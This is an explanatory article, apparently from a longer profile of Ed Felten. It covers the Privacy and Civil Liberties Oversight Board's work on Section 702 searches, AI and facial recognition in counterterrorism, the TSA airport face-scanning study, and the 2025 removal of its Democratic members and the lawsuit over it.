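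The FBI had tightened its rules in 2021 and early 2022. Audits and court opinions later put the share of improper searches at between 1.7 and 4.2 percent. Laperruque calculated that this would mean roughly 3,500 to 8,600 improper searches in 2022. For 2023, the government published the number of distinct search terms (57,094) instead of the number of searches. An agent can search for the same term many times, so the 2022 and 2023 figures do not show how far searching fell.

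All five members agreed that the program was valuable and that Congress should renew it. The majority doubted that searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as the program overall, and said the government had not shown that they were. The report made 19 recommendations, according to MLex's *US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board releases report* (2023). The most important would have required agencies to get a judge's case-by-case approval of search terms linked to Americans before reading the messages those searches found.

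Williams and DiZinno rejected that proposal but did not defend the FBI's record. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that they were so troubled they refused to sign the report. According to a longer extract from its story on the blog The Westerner (2023), they wanted Congress to overhaul Section 702 so that officials could not use it against Americans.

The main question is whether requiring a court order would hinder useful searches. Laperruque says the useful ones mostly concern cyberattacks, foreign plots against Americans, and attempts by foreign spies to recruit them. In many of these cases the American is a victim who could consent to the search. He supports a warrant rule with exceptions for consent, for searches that look for malware, and for searches of data about messages rather than their content. These exceptions work quite well for a hospital under attack by hackers, but less well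 when an investigator cannot yet tell whether someone is a foreign spy's target or his helper, because asking for consent might warn a helper. The investigator could still check who had been in contact with whom, but would need a judge's approval to read the messages.

With the Board split three to two, the recommendation needed Felten's vote, which no staff technologist could have supplied.

### Where Section 702 stands in late 2026

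Congress did not adopt the majority's main proposal. In April 2024 it renewed Section 702 for two years and largely wrote the FBI's own tightened rules into law. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) puts the number of changes at 56. A warrant requirement failed in the House, 212 to 212. The Biden administration had opposed it, according to Brookings. A federal judge in New York later ruled that warrantless searches for an American's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, but the FISA court has rejected the argument that such searches need a warrant.

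Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, the day after the House failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Collection continues under existing orders, which remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The FISA court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives the final date as March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and it could hardly obtain those orders for anything like 246,000 people.

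Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act now, because he expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought an estimate of incidental collection since at least 2012, opposes renewal without major reforms. In a Senate speech that April, Wyden (2026) raised a newer concern, that the government could use AI to sort through huge amounts of data and pick out Americans to search for without a warrant.

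## Artificial intelligence, facial recognition and the end of Felten's service, 2024 to 2026

LeBlanc had complained in 2021 that the XKEYSCORE report ignored machine learning. The Board took up the subject in public on July 11, 2024, at a forum on AI in counterterrorism. Felten asked there whether agencies may use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, if developers trained them on Americans' data. AI usually appears in these debates as a threat to privacy, and he asked how the government could "flip that script" and use it to strengthen privacy. He also asked why wrongful arrests that correlate with race continue, although the error rates of the best facial recognition algorithms now differ much less between groups, and how general frameworks for managing AI risk should change for counterterrorism.

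### Models trained on Americans' data

Surveillance law mostly regulates particular acts, such as collecting, keeping or searching for messages. Foundation models fit these categories poorly. A developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web and much of it about Americans. An agency that buys the finished model has not collected that text, and the model contains no file on anyone that an inspector could open. But the model can reproduce some of the text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers extracted hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2, an early language model, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

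An outright ban would rule out practically every capable language model, since developers train them all on text that includes Americans' data, so it is more useful to ask what an agency does with a model. The rules on US-person queries apply when an analyst searches a database of intercepted messages for an American's name. It is much less clear that they apply when the analyst asks a model about the same person, even if the purpose is the same. An agency could log such prompts and require the same justification for them as for database queries. It would also have to check the answers against original records, because a model can produce a plausible but false claim about a real person.

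The NSA deleted the phone records it had no right to hold, but that would not have been enough if it had already trained a model on them, because the model would have retained what it learned. Engineers can retrain a model without the bad data, which is expensive, or try to remove what it learned from that data, which is difficult to verify. An overseer therefore needs to ask about deletion before training starts.

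### Using AI to protect privacy

Felten had told senators in 2019 that technology could help agencies comply with their own rules, and his question about flipping the script applied the idea to AI. AI might, for example, help audit the FBI's searches for Americans. At the rates of improper searches already found, auditors who read 2,000 searches at random would expect to find between 34 and 84 improper ones. A model could instead score every search and give the auditors the 2,000 that looked most suspicious. If a fifth of those were improper, the auditors would find 400 by reading the same number of searches.

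The auditors would still need a random sample to find what a model misses, because a model trained on past violations will tend to find more of the same kind.

Software could also hide Americans' names in intercepted messages until an analyst showed a need to see them. Whether this improves privacy depends on whether one thinks a computer intrudes on people when it reads their messages. If only human reading counts, automatic filtering clearly protects privacy, but an agency could use the same view to justify collecting far more, on the ground that nobody looks at most of it. A fair test is to hold the amount of collection fixed, because filtering improves privacy when it is applied to messages an agency already has, but may not when the agency uses it to justify new collection.

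### Better algorithms and wrongful arrests

Felten's question about facial recognition involved two facts that seem to conflict. The algorithms have improved very quickly. In 2018 tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these algorithms, the best one failed to find the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent in 2014. But in 2019 NIST also found large demographic differentials, meaning differences in error rates between groups. Many of the 189 algorithms it examined wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces when comparing two photos. These differences varied enormously between developers, however, and a few of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference in false matches when searching a large database.

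A small differential for the best algorithm in NIST's tests does not imply a small one in police use. Many of the test photos are mugshots and visa pictures, in which the person faces the camera in decent light, while a detective may have only a single frame from a ceiling camera, showing half of a face under a cap. The detective's department may also use an older product than those at the top of NIST's rankings, or set it to return weaker matches.

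The way police search also matters. At a border gate, software usually checks whether two photos show the same person. A police search typically returns a candidate list, which ranks faces in a database by how much they resemble the suspect. If the list has 20 people on it, at least 19 are innocent. If the suspect isn't in the database, all 20 are innocent, but the software still ranks one of them first. An officer can easily mistake that resemblance for an identification.

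Detroit police made this mistake with Robert Williams, a Black man arrested in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. According to his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, his expired driver's license photo had come ninth on the list. A security contractor who had seen only the store's video then picked him out of a photo lineup. Two weeks before the Board's forum, Detroit settled his lawsuit and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based solely on a facial recognition result or on a lineup that directly followed one.

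An algorithm that searches millions of faces finds the strangers who look most like the suspect, and a human reviewer is also most likely to confuse these people with him. The human review that many agencies use before an arrest is therefore less independent of the algorithm than it is supposed to be. Suppose the algorithm ranks the wrong man first in one search out of 100, and a reviewer mistakes photos of two random strangers for the same person one time in 20. If these errors were independent, both would fail in one search out of 2,000. But if the reviewer accepts half of the algorithm's lookalikes, both fail in one search out of 200, ten times as often. The lineup was also supposed to be an independent check, but it has the same weakness, because the witness compares a memory, or a video, with a face that a computer chose for its resemblance to the suspect.

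Facial recognition can produce more false matches for one race than another even if the algorithm is equally accurate for both. False matches mostly occur between people of the same race and sex, so their number depends on how many people in the database share the suspect's race and sex. Suppose the algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers within each group. A database with six million photos of one group and two million of another will produce about six false matches for a suspect from the larger group and two for a suspect from the smaller. If police have arrested one group more often, their mugshot database contains more of its members, and each search for a suspect from that group can wrongly match more of them. The gap grows further if police also search for suspects from that group more often.

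This largely answers Felten's question. NIST measures the algorithm's errors, but a wrongful arrest also depends on the photo, the database, the reviewer and the officer who reads the result. An agency can buy the best algorithm on NIST's list without changing any of those other factors.

### Facial recognition at airports

The Board began to examine facial recognition in aviation security in 2019, the year Felten suggested to senators that it study the technology. The staff published the findings in May 2025, after what The Record called a six-year probe. By then Felten had lost his seat and the Board had no quorum, so the findings appeared as a staff report without a vote by members. Felten's only documented role was to suggest the subject and serve on the Board during most of the work. The public record doesn't attribute any finding to him.

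The report covers the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints. At most of the cameras, the software compares a traveler's face with the photo on their identity document. This is much easier than a police search because the traveler stands still in good light and the software makes only one comparison. The software can wrongly accept someone with another person's document, which is a security failure, or wrongly reject the rightful owner, whom an officer then has to check by hand.

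Even a small error rate affects many people at this scale. If two million travelers used the cameras in a day and the software wrongly rejected 1 percent of them, officers would have to check 20,000 people by hand. The average could also conceal a difference between groups. If half of the travelers faced an error rate of 0.5 percent and the other half faced 1.5 percent, 15,000 of the 20,000 would come from the second half.

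The staff concluded that the TSA should be more open about the program and improve its procedures, to protect passengers' data and make the results more accurate. They stressed that the program must remain optional. The TSA planned to extend it to 430 airports. A summary released by Senator Jeff Merkley, a sponsor of a bill to restrict the technology, said the agency would "eventually make it mandatory."

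Travelers who can refuse a face scan can avoid its errors and keep their images out of the system. The option protects them only if they know about it and lose nothing by refusing. The staff's call for openness therefore matters as much as the formal right to refuse. The same error rates would be much harder to defend if the program became mandatory.

### What the Board should examine first

Felten's question about risk frameworks is hard to answer because general frameworks assume conditions that counterterrorism lacks. Under NIST's 2023 framework, organizations are supposed to work out where they use a system, measure how it performs and manage the risks they find. A bank can do this for a lending model because it has thousands of past loans to test the model on, and customers it turns down can complain. Terrorist attacks are so rare that an agency has few confirmed cases for testing. A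 person wrongly flagged by a secret system may never find out and complain, so the agency may never learn of its mistake. A framework for counterterrorism would need a substitute for those complaints, such as an outside reviewer who regularly investigates a random sample of the people flagged.

Participants in the forum disagreed about where the Board should start. One proposal was to check whether agencies had sound AI policies and followed them. Another was to begin with predictive systems, which single out people as likely threats. Others wanted the Board to keep strictly to counterterrorism, the subject Congress had given it.

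Checking policies suits a small board with many lawyers, but the phone-records program had shown how little written rules may reveal about what software does. Failures in predictive systems do more direct harm, since an error can put an innocent person under investigation, but the Board would need data and technical staff to test these systems. There is a good legal argument for keeping to counterterrorism, though it is awkward to apply to a general-purpose model that an agency buys for all of its work. That argument doesn't conflict with putting predictive systems first. The systems that screen travelers and help build terrorist watchlists would have been a sensible place to begin, since they clearly fall within the Board's remit.

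The Board's planned oversight project on AI has produced no public report. PCLOB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* lists reports on five subjects for the year that ended in September 2025, and only the airport study is about a form of AI. The Board does not appear to have published a broader AI report since.

### The removals of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed Felten and LeBlanc asking them to resign within two days. When they did not, the White House notified them that it had terminated them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The White House gave no cause. Trump also removed Franklin, the Board's third Democrat, who did not join the lawsuit that followed, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of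 Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Trump had nominated both Felten and LeBlanc in his first term, because the law lets no more than three of the five members come from one party.

Felten's term was due to expire on January 29, 2025, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), but the law allowed him to stay until the Senate confirmed a successor or another year had passed. His removal took away the last few days of his term and up to a year of further service. LeBlanc lost three years, since his term ran until January 2028.

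### The lawsuit

Felten and LeBlanc sued on February 24, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They mainly argued that the Board's statute prevents a president from removing members without cause. The statute does not say this explicitly, but in 2007 Congress dropped the provision under which members served at the president's pleasure and gave them fixed terms. On this view, a board that exists to criticize the executive branch could hardly do so if the president could dismiss any member who did.

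The government drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, telling the appeals court that the law contained no clear protection against removal, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). It found it "particularly implausible" that Congress had created such a restriction when it significantly rewrote the statute in 2007. This argument has some merit, since Congress could easily have written "only for cause". Still, it is difficult to see why Congress would have removed the words saying that members served at the president's pleasure if it wanted nothing to change.

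Judge Reggie Walton ruled for Felten and LeBlanc on May 21, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reported that he held that Congress had meant to restrict removal and that the Constitution allowed it. He declared the firings void and ordered the Board to treat both men as members.

The next day, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let Trump keep out of office officials he had fired from two other agencies while their cases continued. The government asked for the same treatment here, and on July 1 the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order. The judges saw no reason to weigh the harms differently for the privacy board. They wrote that wrongly shielding officials from the president would "sever a key constitutional link between the People and their elected President." *DC Circ. OKs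 Trump Firing Of Privacy Board Dems, For Now* (Varona, 2025) reports that they also suggested the Board's members lacked the power to decide cases, a power that might have protected them. Eleven judges of the same court considered a request for rehearing on July 18, but Felten and LeBlanc did not get their seats back.

The appeals court then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In 2026 the Court ruled for Trump. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* described the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The day after the ruling, the justices declined to hear an appeal by a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board whom Trump had also fired.

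*Slaughter* badly weakens the case for Felten and LeBlanc, because showing that Congress meant to protect the Board no longer helps them much if Congress had no power to do so. Their best remaining argument is probably that the Board, unlike the Federal Trade Commission, can only make recommendations, so a president who cannot fire its members loses little control over how the government enforces the law. In 2025 the appeals court seemed unimpressed by the Board's lack of power, mentioning only that its members did not decide cases.

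The appeal was evidently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the fired members and warned that the case could affect other agencies. A victory could return LeBlanc to the Board but not Felten, because his possible extra year ended on January 29, 2026.

### A board of one

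The removals left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. There is no sign that anyone has joined her, so the Board still lacks a quorum in December 2026. It has no technologist member, and its technical knowledge again comes only from its staff.

The Board has continued to work under a policy it adopted in October 2024, while Felten still served. According to ISOC Live, the policy allows staff to investigate, issue reports and make recommendations even if only one member remains. The agency calls fiscal year 2025 the most productive in its history, but that year began in October 2024, almost four months before the removals. Some of its output reflects work from that earlier period, such as the January 2025 report on foreign racially motivated extremism.

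Since then the staff has published the airport study and an addendum to the report on extremism. It has also reviewed how the intelligence agencies carry out Executive Order 14086, which limits US surveillance to meet European objections and supports the current agreement on transferring Europeans' data to American companies. The staff examined the agencies' procedures, guidance and training. PCLOB reports that the agencies successfully updated their policies to comply, but this doesn't prove that their collection and search systems follow those policies.

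The Board's new project on Section 702 was a larger loss. LeBlanc had led the effort to start it, and the Board had approved it three to one in late 2024. In February 2025 he said that the prospect of a renewal debate without the Board "keeps me up at night," and that he hoped earlier opposition to the project would not stop the report. The agency's list for fiscal 2025 contains no report on Section 702.
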